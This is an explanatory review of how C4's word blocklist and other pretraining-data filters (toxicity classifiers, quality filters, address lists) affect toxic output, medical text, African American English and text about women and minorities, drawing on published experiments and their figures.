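Splitting a word does little harm in itself. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can't include most medical terms, and models learn long drug names from fragments. But they learn them from training data in which the fragments appear together many times in informative sentences. In T5's training data, "s" and "ex" appeared in many other words, but almost never in a sentence about a patient's sex.

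To solve this, developers would have needed to restore the removed text as well as add "sex" to the vocabulary. If they had only added the word, it would have had its own vector, but the corpus contained so few examples that training would hardly have changed that vector from its random starting values.

Further training on medical records, which routinely state the patient's sex, can teach T5 what the two fragments mean together. But it doesn't change the vocabulary, which developers set before training begins. A new model that reuses T5's tokenizer will split "sex" the same way, even if its training text was never filtered with the list.

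## Does filtering make models less toxic, and what does it cost?

A language model learns to imitate its training data, so a model trained on less abuse should produce less of it. In what seems to be the only experiment to train one model on C4 with its blocklist and another on C4 without it, the blocklist reduced toxic output by about a quarter. It also removed a fifth of the training text, yet missed plenty of offensive text.

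### What the list lets through

The three native speakers who checked the dialect labels for Deas and colleagues also judged whether a language model could appropriately produce a given text and whether the text reinforced a stereotype of African American English or its speakers. They answered these questions only for texts that seemed human-written and contained features of the dialect.

Inappropriate and stereotyping texts were less common in C4 than in the version without the blocklist, so the list removed some of what the C4 team wanted to remove. But the readers still considered 28.9 percent of the texts left in C4 inappropriate and 24.5 percent stereotyping. Many of these contained misspellings of listed words, such as "fuk".

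Another three readers might have given quite different percentages, because agreement among these three was low. Their kappa was only 0.19 for appropriateness and −0.02, no better than chance, for stereotypes.

Word lists also miss offensive text that contains no listed word in any spelling. In their 2026 audit, Stranisci and colleagues tested 257,210 sentences that had passed all four of their filters, including the Shutterstock list. They used three guardrails, which are models like Llama-Guard that screen a chatbot's input and output. One of them, MD-Judge, placed 2,948 of the sentences, or 1.1 percent, in its representation and toxicity category.

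The Shutterstock list consists mostly of sexual terms, so it predictably missed hate speech, but it also missed sexual text. About a fifth of the warnings from another guardrail, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, were for sexual content. One sentence that passed every filter advertises webcam sex shows without using a listed word.

A guardrail's warning does not prove that a sentence is harmful. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences from the audit, weighing the harm of keeping each one against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 91.3 percent of those the guardrails flagged and 88.5 percent of those the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences the systems disagreed on, so these rates don't apply to flagged text in general. Even so, people would probably keep many of the 2,948 sentences.

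### The same model with and without the list

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters to compare ways of preparing a corpus. In one comparison, they took C4 without the blocklist and removed near-duplicate pages. They trained one model on all of this text and another on the 78.6 percent that remained after they applied the Shutterstock list with the any-match rule. That share is consistent with the loss of 21 percent of tokens between the two released versions of C4.

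They then gave each model the beginnings of sentences and had it write 25 continuations of each. Perspective, a scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, rated each continuation from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted those with 0.5 or more as toxic. They also trained models on text they had filtered with Perspective instead of the list, by deleting every document above a chosen score.

| | No filter | Shutterstock list | Perspective, above 0.7 | Perspective, above 0.5 |
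|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text kept | 100% | 78.6% | 85.8% | 75.8% |
| Toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation | 84.6% | 74.7% | 71.3% | 65.2% |
| Non-toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation | 41.8% | 31.8% | 34.8% | 30.0% |
| Toxic continuations of prompts about gender, race and religion | 3.9% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Average change in toxic output | | −25.6% | −23.8% | −35.0% |
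| Average change in recognising toxic text | | −1.8% | −1.6% | −1.8% |

The one-quarter fall in toxic output is the average of the relative changes in the three rows above it. Three in four toxic prompts still produced at least one toxic continuation, but this measure is strict, because a prompt counts if even one of its 25 continuations is toxic. If all the toxic prompts were equally likely to produce toxic continuations, the fall from 84.6 to 74.7 percent on this measure would mean the share of toxic continuations fell from about 7 to 5 percent.

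The last row shows how well the models recognise abuse, which developers often want them to do, for instance to help moderate a forum. Longpre and colleagues gave each model further training on labelled examples and tested it on four sets of hateful or offensive text. The model trained on data filtered with the list did 1.8 percent worse on average.

A difference this small could be chance, because the paper's scores for unfiltered C4 in two separate comparisons differ by 1.9 points on one of the four tests. But recognition declined steadily as the Perspective filter became stricter, by up to 5.2 percent, so the list probably did cause a small loss.

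The list was somewhat less efficient than the classifier. Based on interpolation between the last two columns, a Perspective filter would have had to delete about 16 percent of the text to match what the list achieved by deleting 21 percent. This comparison favours Perspective, however, because Perspective also scored the output, and a filter tends to do better when the same tool is used to evaluate it.

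The list had a similar effect on the Pile, a corpus that includes books, research papers and court filings as well as web pages. Toxic output fell by 28 percent, and the list removed 29 percent of the text. The Pile's documents are on average 2.4 times as long as C4's, which probably explains much of the larger loss of text.

Longpre and colleagues tested the effect on general knowledge only for the Perspective filters, not for the list, using about 30 sets of questions. Deleting the C4 documents that scored above 0.5 lowered the results by 2 percent on average, and by 4.2 percent on questions based on Wikipedia. The researchers suggest that the models may simply have had too little text.

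Another of their results counts against that explanation. When they deleted the 8 percent of C4 that Perspective rated least toxic, question answering improved by 1.7 percent and recognition of toxic text by 1.4 percent, although the model had less text to learn from. Toxic output rose by 15.6 percent. A filter's effect therefore depends on which pages it removes as well as how many, so the result for Perspective can't substitute for the missing result for the blocklist.

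### Filtering C4 a second time

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) also deleted documents by Perspective score, but they used far lower thresholds and so filtered much more heavily. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 with the blocklist already applied, so their results show what a classifier adds to the list. They measured toxicity by counting how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

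| Documents deleted | Documents kept | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| Score above 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| Score above 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| Score above 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |

Deleting the first 15 percent of documents produced most of the improvement for non-toxic prompts. Deleting another 63 percent of the corpus lowered the rate by only 11 more points.

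The strictest filter made the model worse at predicting text. It predicted ordinary C4 text only about as well as a 417-million-parameter model trained on all of C4. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 50.1 to 34.9 percent. Loss rose by 7 percent on the least toxic pages and by 34 percent on the most toxic ones.

Human raters confirmed that the filtered models were less toxic, but after strong filtering they judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Of the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2 percent contained the word "gay".

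Perspective can understate the benefit of filtering because, as a model becomes less abusive, harmless text makes up a larger share of what Perspective flags as toxic. Longpre and colleagues also used Perspective, so some of the output it flagged from their filtered models may have been harmless too.

### How well the models handle dialect

Welbl and colleagues also tested how well the models predicted tweets in two varieties of English, using Blodgett and colleagues' collection. The model trained on ordinary C4 had a loss of 5.53 per token on tweets in African American English and 4.77 on tweets in White-aligned English.

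The gap is easier to picture as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 100 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally likely tokens. The perplexity is about 252 on the African American English tweets and about 118 on the others, so the model gave each token in the first group less than half the probability, on average, that it gave each token in the second.

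Welbl and colleagues think the gap probably exists because so little of C4 is in African American English. The blocklist adds to that scarcity but is not its main cause. Tweets in the dialect may also be harder to predict because they contain more unusual spellings, which a model has to predict in fragments.

Filtering by Perspective score made the gap wider. Loss rose on both sets of tweets, but more on those in African American English.

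Perspective also scored the filtered models' text as toxic more often after African American English tweets than after White-aligned ones. With the strictest filter, the rates were 22 and 14 percent. Human raters found no such difference, giving the continuations average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, well within the margin of error for 100 samples each. Perspective tends to give higher scores to African American English itself, which may explain the disagreement.

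Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a much larger effect on dialect, but they did not filter a pretraining corpus. They started with OpenAI's GPT-2 medium, a finished model of about 350 million parameters, and made it less toxic in four ways:

- They trained it further on harmless comments.
- They used a classifier to nudge its internal activity away from toxic text as it wrote.
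- They combined its predictions with those of a second model that had learned to tell toxic text from harmless text, a method called GeDi.
- They had it write ten continuations and kept the least toxic.

Their test texts were better matched than those of Welbl and colleagues. Each harmless tweet in African American English had an equivalent in White-aligned English, so the two sets covered the same subjects. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English versions. As the researchers strengthened the detoxification method GeDi, the ratio rose to nearly 400.

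Crowdworkers also compared the treated models' continuations with those of the original GPT-2. All the treated models produced off-topic text more often when the prompt was in African American English. With these prompts, the workers preferred GeDi's continuation for staying on topic half as often as they did with White-aligned prompts.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments that all four methods rely on. Labellers who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse also targets minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear in many comments that labellers correctly mark as toxic. A classifier trained on these comments learns to treat the dialect and the identity words as signs of toxicity.

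A blocklist uses no labelled comments, so it can't acquire these errors the way a classifier does. Its errors come from the words on the list and from where people use them. The classifier experiments therefore make it plausible that C4's list also makes a model worse at handling African American English, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how much worse.

#### Is there a direct test?

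Neither Longpre and colleagues nor Welbl and colleagues compared how models trained with and without the blocklist perform on dialect text. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) describes a suitable test, which uses tweets that Blodgett and colleagues' model classified as more than 80 percent likely to be either African American English or White-aligned English. The test reports loss per byte rather than per token so that models with different tokenizers can be compared.

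In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) included these tweets in a collection of test texts from 546 sources and subjects. They also corrected an error that had turned emojis into strings of code in the earlier version. They trained six one-billion-parameter models on different corpora, with the same vocabulary and number of training tokens, and removed any test passages they found in the training text.

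The six corpora included C4 but not a version of C4 without the blocklist. The other five differ from C4 in their sources and in many filtering steps, so even a very poor score for the C4 model on African American English could not be attributed to the blocklist. Because the team published its code and settings, training a seventh model on C4 without the blocklist would be straightforward.

### How well the models handle text about different groups

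Welbl and colleagues used Wikipedia sentences to test whether filtering training data harms a model's predictions more for text about some people than others. The model trained on standard C4 predicted sentences about actresses and actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. The model trained on C4 further filtered by Perspective score did worse on both, and the loss rose more for actresses.

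The pattern was similar for sentences about Americans of different ethnic backgrounds. The ordinary model predicted text about Hispanic Americans best, with a loss of 3.46 against 3.68 for European Americans. Yet filtering harmed predictions about Hispanic Americans the most, so the resulting inequality was new.

These results don't carry over directly to word lists, but the equal scores for actresses and actors suggest that training on text filtered with the Shutterstock list didn't seriously damage this model's ability to write about women. The list removes sentences about women more often than sentences about men, so serious damage should have produced a gap in the scores. The inference is weaker because Wikipedia biographies are an easy case and nobody measured the same gap without the list. The test also didn't include text about sexual and gender minorities, of which the list removes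 more.

#### Why a small rise in loss can hide a large bias

Loss is also a forgiving measure. Welbl and colleagues demonstrate this for filters that screen a model's output. Suppose a filter accepts any given text with a probability of at least *ε*. The filtered model then produces each text with at least *ε* times its original probability. Since loss is the negative logarithm of probability, divided by the number of tokens *n*, it can rise by at most

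−ln(*ε*) / *n*

If a filter rejects 99 percent of all texts that mention actresses, *ε* is 0.01, and the loss per token on a 100-token text can rise by at most 0.046. A system with this filter would almost never write about actresses, but its loss would look nearly normal.

The formula applies only to output filters, though Welbl and colleagues think filtering training data raises the same concern. A large gap in loss is good evidence of bias, but a model with a small gap may still be biased. Studies of the blocklist's effect on identity groups would therefore have to examine what models write as well as how well they predict text.

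### What happens when developers train the model further

Most people now use language models that developers have trained further after pretraining to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and avoid abuse. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggested in 2023 that pretraining should teach a model well what toxic text is, and that later methods should curb what it writes. Two experiments from 2025 tested similar ideas.

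#### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained one-billion-parameter models on C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised 4chan's share from 0 to 25 percent. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic and used Perspective, here on a scale from 0 to 100, to score the output on two standard sets of prompts, Toxigen and RealToxicityPrompts.

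| Treatment after pretraining | Toxigen, C4 only | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Training on preferred answers (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
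| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Without treatment, the model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained only on C4, but after any of the treatments it was less toxic. Steering helped most when about 10 percent of the training text came from 4chan, and helped less above that share.

Steering means shifting a model's internal activity away from a concept while it writes. Li and colleagues explain their result by how a model stores concepts. Each corresponds roughly to a direction in the model's internal space, but there are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. They define the entanglement of concept *i* as

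max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. In a toy model with 12 concepts in four dimensions, a concept with few training examples was highly entangled, and became less so as the researchers added examples. If toxicity shares a direction with something harmless, steering away from one also damages the other.

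Strong steering harmed both models' general ability, especially that of the model whose training data included 4chan text. It is fairer to compare the 4chan model under weak steering with the C4 model under medium steering, which scored 28.3 on Toxigen and 20.4 on RealToxicityPrompts. The weakly steered 4chan model was less toxic on both tests, though only barely on RealToxicityPrompts, and it also predicted ordinary text better.

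The experiment did not test the blocklist, because the C4 text in all of these models had already passed it. The pages deleted from C4 may not have had the same effect as text from 4chan's political board, which is dense with abuse, since the blocklist also deletes court judgments and advice on infant care. The experiment does weaken the assumption that less toxic training data always makes a finished model less toxic.

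#### Keeping only the safest text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used language models and a trained classifier to rate the harmfulness of web text from 0 (harmless) to 5. They then trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of this text, and gave each model the same training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests.

Finally, they trained the models on school mathematics problems. Even harmless training like this can make a model stop refusing harmful requests. The table shows how often each model complied with such requests afterward. From the third row on, each row adds to the one before.

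| Text used in pretraining | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Adding rewritten versions of text rated 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Adding refusals based on text rated 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| Adding moral lessons based on the same text | 20.0% |

Keeping only the safest text made the model slightly less safe; the improvement came from the additions. In one rewrite, a web page offering a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. When the team also marked unsafe passages with a special tag and steered the model away from that tag, the rate fell to 8.4 percent.

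Maini and colleagues argue that a model can't learn how to respond to unsafe text if its training data contains none. That may be right, but the model trained only on text rated 0 also had a narrower range of training data, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. The five-point difference is also small compared with the effect of the additions, some of which teach refusal directly.

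Rathi and Radford's work on medicine complicates the argument, because their model that had never read a medical term was easier to train to refuse health questions than the unfiltered one. The results may differ because a filter can remove medicine more completely than fraud or harassment. Medicine has its own vocabulary, but requests for help with fraud or harassment use everyday words that a model will learn from harmless text anyway.

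C4's blocklist is far milder than a filter that keeps only the safest text, and it leaves enough abuse in the corpus for a model to learn to recognize it. Any harm to later safety training should therefore be smaller. The benefit is also uncertain, because Longpre and colleagues measured the one-quarter reduction in toxic output before any safety training, and none of these studies tested whether it remains afterward.

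## Do other kinds of filter do less damage?

Most alternatives to C4's blocklist keep more harmless text in at least one respect. A list of blocked web addresses doesn't remove a medical paper for containing the word "sex", and toxicity classifiers have removed far fewer mentions of women than the Shutterstock list did. But classifiers also make errors, and quality filters removed much more text while leaving most of the abuse in place. The most promising approach still starts with a word list, then uses a classifier to check the text it flags.

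### Blocking sites instead of words

A web-address list can exclude a page before any program reads its text. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) used one to build RefinedWeb, a corpus of about five trillion tokens from Common Crawl, which they describe in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*. They rejected word lists because C4's had removed legal and medical text, and classifiers because Welbl and colleagues had found that these delete too much text from minorities.

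They started with a public list of 4.6 million sites, apparently a later version of the UT1 list that OSCAR used. About 4.5 million of the entries are adult sites, and only 390 are in the category for hate and racism. Such a list can block a lot of pornography but very little hate speech, since people also post hate speech on ordinary forums.

Address lists make few errors, but a single error can remove many pages. Penedo and colleagues tried their list on 832 million pages, and it matched 6.04 million, or 0.73 percent. They checked by hand every entry that matched more than 4,000 pages and found blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites among them. Fewer than 100 entries were wrong, but these accounted for a significant part of what the list would have deleted. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* notes that UT1 also covers several social networks, because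 their users may post adult material. One such entry could remove a lot of casual writing, including African American English.

The team also searched the addresses themselves for words. The program blocks any address that contains a term such as "groupsex", even inside a longer string. It matches "porn" only as a whole word, and it blocks an address for milder words such as "sex" and "webcam" only if it finds two of them. An address ending in "same-sex-marriage" would therefore pass, whereas C4's filter deletes a page for using that phrase in a sentence. The team chose the words partly by looking at pages that ToxicBERT, a toxicity classifier, had rated as extreme, so the method still relies partly on a classifier.

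The match rate of 0.73 percent is about a tenth of the share that C4's blocklist removed. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because C4's list ran on pages that had already passed other filters, and the 0.73 percent excludes pages caught by the search for words in addresses. Deas and colleagues found that the African American English label was more common in RefinedWeb than in C4, which also suggests less damage, but the two corpora differ in many other ways. Nobody seems to have measured how often an address list removes a particular dialect or text about women.

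An address rule also treats every page on a site the same way. Penedo and colleagues expected other developers to combine RefinedWeb with existing collections, so they blocked the sites those collections come from. These included Wikipedia and the US government site that hosts the medical database PubMed. A developer who trained a model on RefinedWeb alone would miss a large body of medical writing, though no sexual word had triggered its removal.

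### Borrowing a search engine's labels

*Scaling Language Models* (2021), which presents DeepMind's model Gopher, describes a filter based on SafeSearch, the tool that hides explicit results in Google's search engine. SafeSearch uses various signals from the web to identify explicit content, and the Gopher team removed the pages it flagged. The team preferred it to word lists because Dodge and colleagues had shown that such lists delete too much inoffensive text associated with minorities.

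This is a reason to avoid word lists, but it isn't evidence that SafeSearch does better. Google doesn't publish SafeSearch's rules, so outsiders can't check whether it deletes fewer pages of sexual-health advice. Google also designed it to control what people see when they search, which is close to what Shutterstock wanted from its list. Gopher's training data also included C4, probably the standard version, so some of that data had probably been filtered with the blocklist anyway.

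### Toxicity classifiers

A classifier can in principle tell apart two uses of the same word. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* gives example sentences containing commonly blocked words. One contains "gays" and is a question about the political power of gays and lesbians, while another contains "sodomy" and is an attack on gay people. A blocklist with both words deletes both sentences, but a classifier could keep the question if it had been trained on examples that showed the difference.

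The classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, so it learns their mistakes too. For *Dolma*, the Allen Institute for AI trained two classifiers, one for hate and one for sexual or obscene material, on forum comments from a Jigsaw collection. The comments carry labels such as "toxic", "obscene", "threat" and "identity hate". Xu and colleagues traced the bias against dialect and identity words to labelled comments of this kind.

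Some developers also train a classifier to copy another classifier's judgements. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a guide to building pretraining corpora, describes a model trained on 320,000 Jigsaw examples to reproduce Perspective's scores. Its developers evaluated it by how closely its scores followed Perspective's on 50,000 Common Crawl documents. If Perspective gives a harmless sentence a high score because it contains "gay", a perfect copy will do the same, and the shared error will count as a success in this evaluation.

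Stranisci and Hardmeier included three classifiers and two quality filters in their study of people named on the web. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed, with the Shutterstock list for comparison.

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Women of post-colonial origin | Men of post-colonial origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
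| Dolma's hate classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Quality filter, Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| Quality filter, OpenWebText | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

All three classifiers removed less than 1 percent of the mentions in every group, but two of them removed mentions less evenly across groups than the list did. The list removed Western women's names at 1.8 times the rate of Western men's. The ratio was 3 for Dolma's classifier and more than 4 for profanity-check, a free program that the developers of the Pile used. Only Perspective removed mentions at nearly the same rate in every group, and it removed almost none.

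The balance of the corpus depends more on the difference in percentage points than on the ratio. That difference was 1.9 points for the list and 0.6 for Dolma's classifier, so the classifier reduced women's share of the corpus less. Its high ratio would become a problem if a developer made the classifier much stricter and the ratio stayed the same.

A low removal rate can also mean that a classifier misses a lot of harmful text. Stranisci and Hardmeier had no human judgements of which sentences were harmful, so they couldn't measure any filter's precision or recall. They set Perspective and profanity-check to delete only sentences that scored at least 0.8, and a lower threshold would have removed more. The classifiers often flagged different sentences. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8 percent of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged.

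The share of text flagged as toxic can be very different for whole documents than for single sentences. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an audit of several corpora, ran a classifier on each sentence and counted a document as toxic if any of its sentences was flagged. This method flagged 5.75 percent of C4's documents, while a lexicon of offensive terms flagged 0.01 percent. The audit suggests that the classifier may have found subtler abuse that C4's blocklist missed.

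That may be partly true, but the audit also uses the any-match rule, applied to sentences instead of words. If the classifier wrongly flags 3 harmless sentences in 1,000 and the errors are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.997^20, or 5.8 percent, of harmless documents with 20 sentences. A developer who deleted documents this way would lose long ones most often, as C4's developers did.

### Quality filters

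Quality filters select documents that resemble a reference collection, rather than screening for harm. Stranisci and Hardmeier built two using the method published for GPT-3, one with Wikipedia as its reference and the other with OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had recommended. They trained each filter on 50,000 documents from its reference and 50,000 random web documents.

These filters removed 11 to 45 percent of the mentions but kept most of the sentences that the word lists and toxicity classifiers had flagged. The Wikipedia version kept 85 percent of all sentences and 90.5 percent of the flagged ones (the paper's text gives 93.5). The OpenWebText version kept 55 percent of all sentences and 69.3 percent of the flagged ones. The flagged sentences' share of the text therefore rose by about 6 percent for Wikipedia and 26 percent for OpenWebText.

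Other developers train a small language model on Wikipedia and delete the pages it predicts badly. *What's in the Box?* (2021), a study of undesirable content in Common Crawl, found that this method seems to remove many sexual websites but misses much of the hate speech that other methods detect. A racist essay in fluent, formal English may well look more like Wikipedia than a harmless product list does.

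#### Whose pages score badly

*AboutMe* shows that much of the damage from quality filters falls on particular subjects and occupations. The study applied six quality filters and four language detectors to pages from websites whose creators describe themselves. To compare the filters that score pages, the researchers removed the lowest-scoring 10 percent under each. If a filter removed pages from every subject at the same rate, each subject would lose about 10 percent of its pages.

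| Reference for the quality filter | Subjects that lost the most pages |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText and books (as for GPT-3) | Homes 21%, real estate 18%, cleaning services 18% |
| OpenWebText | Real estate 20%, homes 18%, furniture and jewelry 17% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Blogs 21%, furniture and jewelry 20%, homes 19% |
| Wikipedia | Cleaning services 22%, homes 20%, insurance and care 16% |

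The filters gave high scores to news, research or entertainment, depending on the reference text. Legal and research websites scored well under the Wikipedia filter, so it tends to keep professional writing of the kind that C4's blocklist often deletes. The losses were heaviest in everyday commerce and trades. Home inspectors lost 33 percent of their pages under the GPT-3 filter, and people who call themselves "momma" or "mama" lost about 20 percent under the Wikipedia filter. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower, though the relationship was weak.

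Simple rules also remove more pages on some subjects than on others. Gopher's rules on length, repetition, symbols and common words removed 47 percent of pages from women's fashion websites and 19 percent from legal ones. The researchers read some of the pages in categories that lost many and found lists of product names and specifications that had probably accompanied pictures. Much of this text may have little value for a language model. The researchers expected filters to favour organizations, which can afford editors, but nearly all the filters kept individuals' pages more often than organizations' pages.

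*AboutMe* left out race and gender because people seldom state them on such pages, but it summarizes an experiment by Gururangan and colleagues (2022), who applied GPT-3's quality filter to high-school newspapers. The filter was more likely to rate text as high quality if it came from a wealthier, more educated or urban area. Students in poorer and rural areas presumably write about many of the same events as students elsewhere, so this is stronger evidence of bias than a comparison between news reports and advertisements for cleaning services.

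The same problem occurs with images, even when the filter uses no word list. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) audited a filter applied to a collection of 12.8 billion pairs of images and captions. The filter used OpenAI's CLIP model to score how well each caption matched its image, and kept the top 30 percent. This step excluded material related to LGBTQ+ people, older women, younger men and non-Western countries more often than other material. An earlier step had used classifiers to remove sexual content, but plenty of it remained.

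### Sixteen filters and African American English

Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters on documents from RedPajama-v2. They took equal numbers labelled African American English and White-aligned English, all with scores of at least 0.8 from Blodgett and colleagues' model. The filters use different scales, so the researchers converted each score *x* to

*z* = (*x* − mean) / standard deviation

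A higher *z* means a filter is more likely to keep the document. Thirteen of the 16 filters, including a language detector and the toxicity classifier from Dolma, gave higher average scores to White-aligned English.

The evidence is narrower than the count of 16 filters makes it look. Four of them appear to be separate ratings from one system, QuRating, which uses a language model to judge text by four criteria. Several others are versions of the same simple classifier with different reference texts. Only one of the 16 is a toxicity classifier, so the test mainly covers quality filters.

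The study also compares average scores instead of removal rates. Suppose a filter's scores follow a bell curve, with African American English averaging 0.1 standard deviations below the overall mean and White-aligned English 0.1 above it. Deleting roughly the lowest tenth of pages would remove 12 percent of the first group and 8 percent of the second, while keeping only the highest tenth would retain 8 percent of the first and 12 percent of the second. The same gap in scores can have very different effects, and the study doesn't show whether any of these filters comes close to the disparity of the blocklist, which removed 42 percent of African American English and 6.2 percent of White-aligned English.

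The labels are a more serious problem, because native speakers found no features of African American English in most of the C4 documents with dialect scores this high. Many were lists of search terms, which a good quality filter should score badly. If RedPajama-v2 contains similar pages, they partly explain the low averages. Length may matter too. The documents labelled African American English were about a third shorter, and *AboutMe* found that most model-based filters give longer pages higher scores.

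Two of the three exceptions were filters that used Wikipedia as their reference. Subject matter may explain this, since many of the labelled pages name musicians and *AboutMe* found that a Wikipedia classifier scores music websites highly.

In a second test, Deas and colleagues used transcripts of conversations, hip-hop lyrics and tweets, all in African American English or something close to it. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts highest, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. The test had no matching texts in White-aligned English, so it can't show whether the filters favor one dialect over the other. It suggests that many filters can give natural speech in African American English relatively good scores. But transcripts are rare on the web, and the researchers think the choice of sources may affect the amount of African American English in a corpus more than the choice of filter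 does.

### Having a classifier reread what the list flags

A developer can also keep the word list but not remove a document just because it contains a listed word. For Llama 3, Meta's developers combined word counts with other signals. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, they also detected toxic text without removing it and used the information at a later stage. Token-level filtering, which Rathi and Radford tried on medical text, filters out individual tokens and keeps the rest of the document.

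The most direct comparison is in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues), the study that tried to keep certain biological knowledge out of language models. The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on unfiltered text, on text filtered by a blocklist alone, and on text filtered by a blocklist whose matches were deleted only if a classifier confirmed them. Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models were trained on as much text as the unfiltered ones.

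In the final stage of training, the classifier reduced the share of removed documents from 9.36 to 4.96 percent. In the longer main stage, the blocklist alone removed 8.42 percent, and a more lenient version of the classifier reduced this to 0.94 percent. The standard version's share must lie between those two figures.

| Test | No filter | Blocklist alone | Blocklist and classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
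| MMLU (academic subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 43.9% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 78.4% |
| LAMBADA (missing last words) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 51.8% |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.4% |
| Average of these four | 56.05% | 55.53% | 57.37% |
| Questions on the filtered subject | 39.7% | 29.9% | 30.5% |

The two filters were about equally good at keeping unwanted knowledge out of the model, as the last row shows, where lower scores are better. The second filter deleted about half as many documents in the final stage, and the model trained with it scored 1.84 points higher on general knowledge than the model trained with the blocklist alone.

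That advantage is probably smaller than it looks. More than half of it comes from LAMBADA, and elsewhere the paper gives the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score as 51.9 percent instead of 47.1. These scores are for what seems to be the same model, yet they differ by more than the two filters do. With the second set of scores, the unfiltered model's average would be 57.3 percent, almost the same as that of the model trained with both steps. The comparison is good evidence that the classifier saves text, but only weak evidence that the saved text improves a model.

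Rereading by a classifier also left many errors. The documents it confirmed for deletion included a news report on oil prices, a page about a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting code. The first two mention the Covid pandemic. O'Brien and colleagues had chosen to delete too much rather than too little, and set the classifier's threshold for removal at only 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of its training labels came from Llama 3.3, which they had instructed to mark borderline cases for removal, and a classifier can learn a bias from automated labels as easily as from human ones.

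#### Would this work for C4?

Nobody seems to have tried the method with the Shutterstock list. It could only reduce the number of harmless pages lost, because a page would have to fail both steps to be removed, but it would miss some unwanted pages that the list alone removes.

The relative gap between groups could still grow. Each group's removal rate would be the list's rate for that group multiplied by the share of flagged pages that the classifier confirms. Suppose it confirmed 60 percent of the flagged pages in African American English and 40 percent of those in White-aligned English. The removal rates would fall from 42 and 6.2 percent to 25 and 2.5 percent, but the ratio between them would rise from about 7 to 10. Given what Xu and colleagues found about classifiers and dialect, the classifier is likely to confirm a larger share of the flagged pages in African American English unless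 the developers correct for it.

### What the filters cost to run and to correct

Saving computing power is no longer a strong reason to use a word list alone. In *Deep Ignorance*, building and running the two-step filter took 0.83 percent as much computing as training the model. About 70 percent of that went into preparing examples and training the classifier. If the classifier had read every document instead of only the flagged ones, the total would have been about 3.5 percent, by simple scaling. The proportion would be smaller for larger language models, since the classifier needn't grow with them. The Google engineers who built C4 in 2019 had fewer good classifiers to choose from, and a list took almost no computing to run.

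Lists are much easier to inspect and correct than classifiers. Anyone can read the Shutterstock list, see that "sex" will delete medical papers, and take the word out. Penedo and colleagues repaired their address list by removing fewer than 100 entries. A classifier's errors are spread across millions of parameters, and correcting them usually means collecting better labels and retraining it. But people don't always inspect the lists they use, as the C4 team showed by using Shutterstock's list unchanged.

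Many developers publish too little for outsiders to compare what any filters they used removed with what C4's blocklist would have removed. In their survey, Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of a filter for harmful text in the reports on ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. The report on Google's Gemma says only that the team used rules and classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality text.

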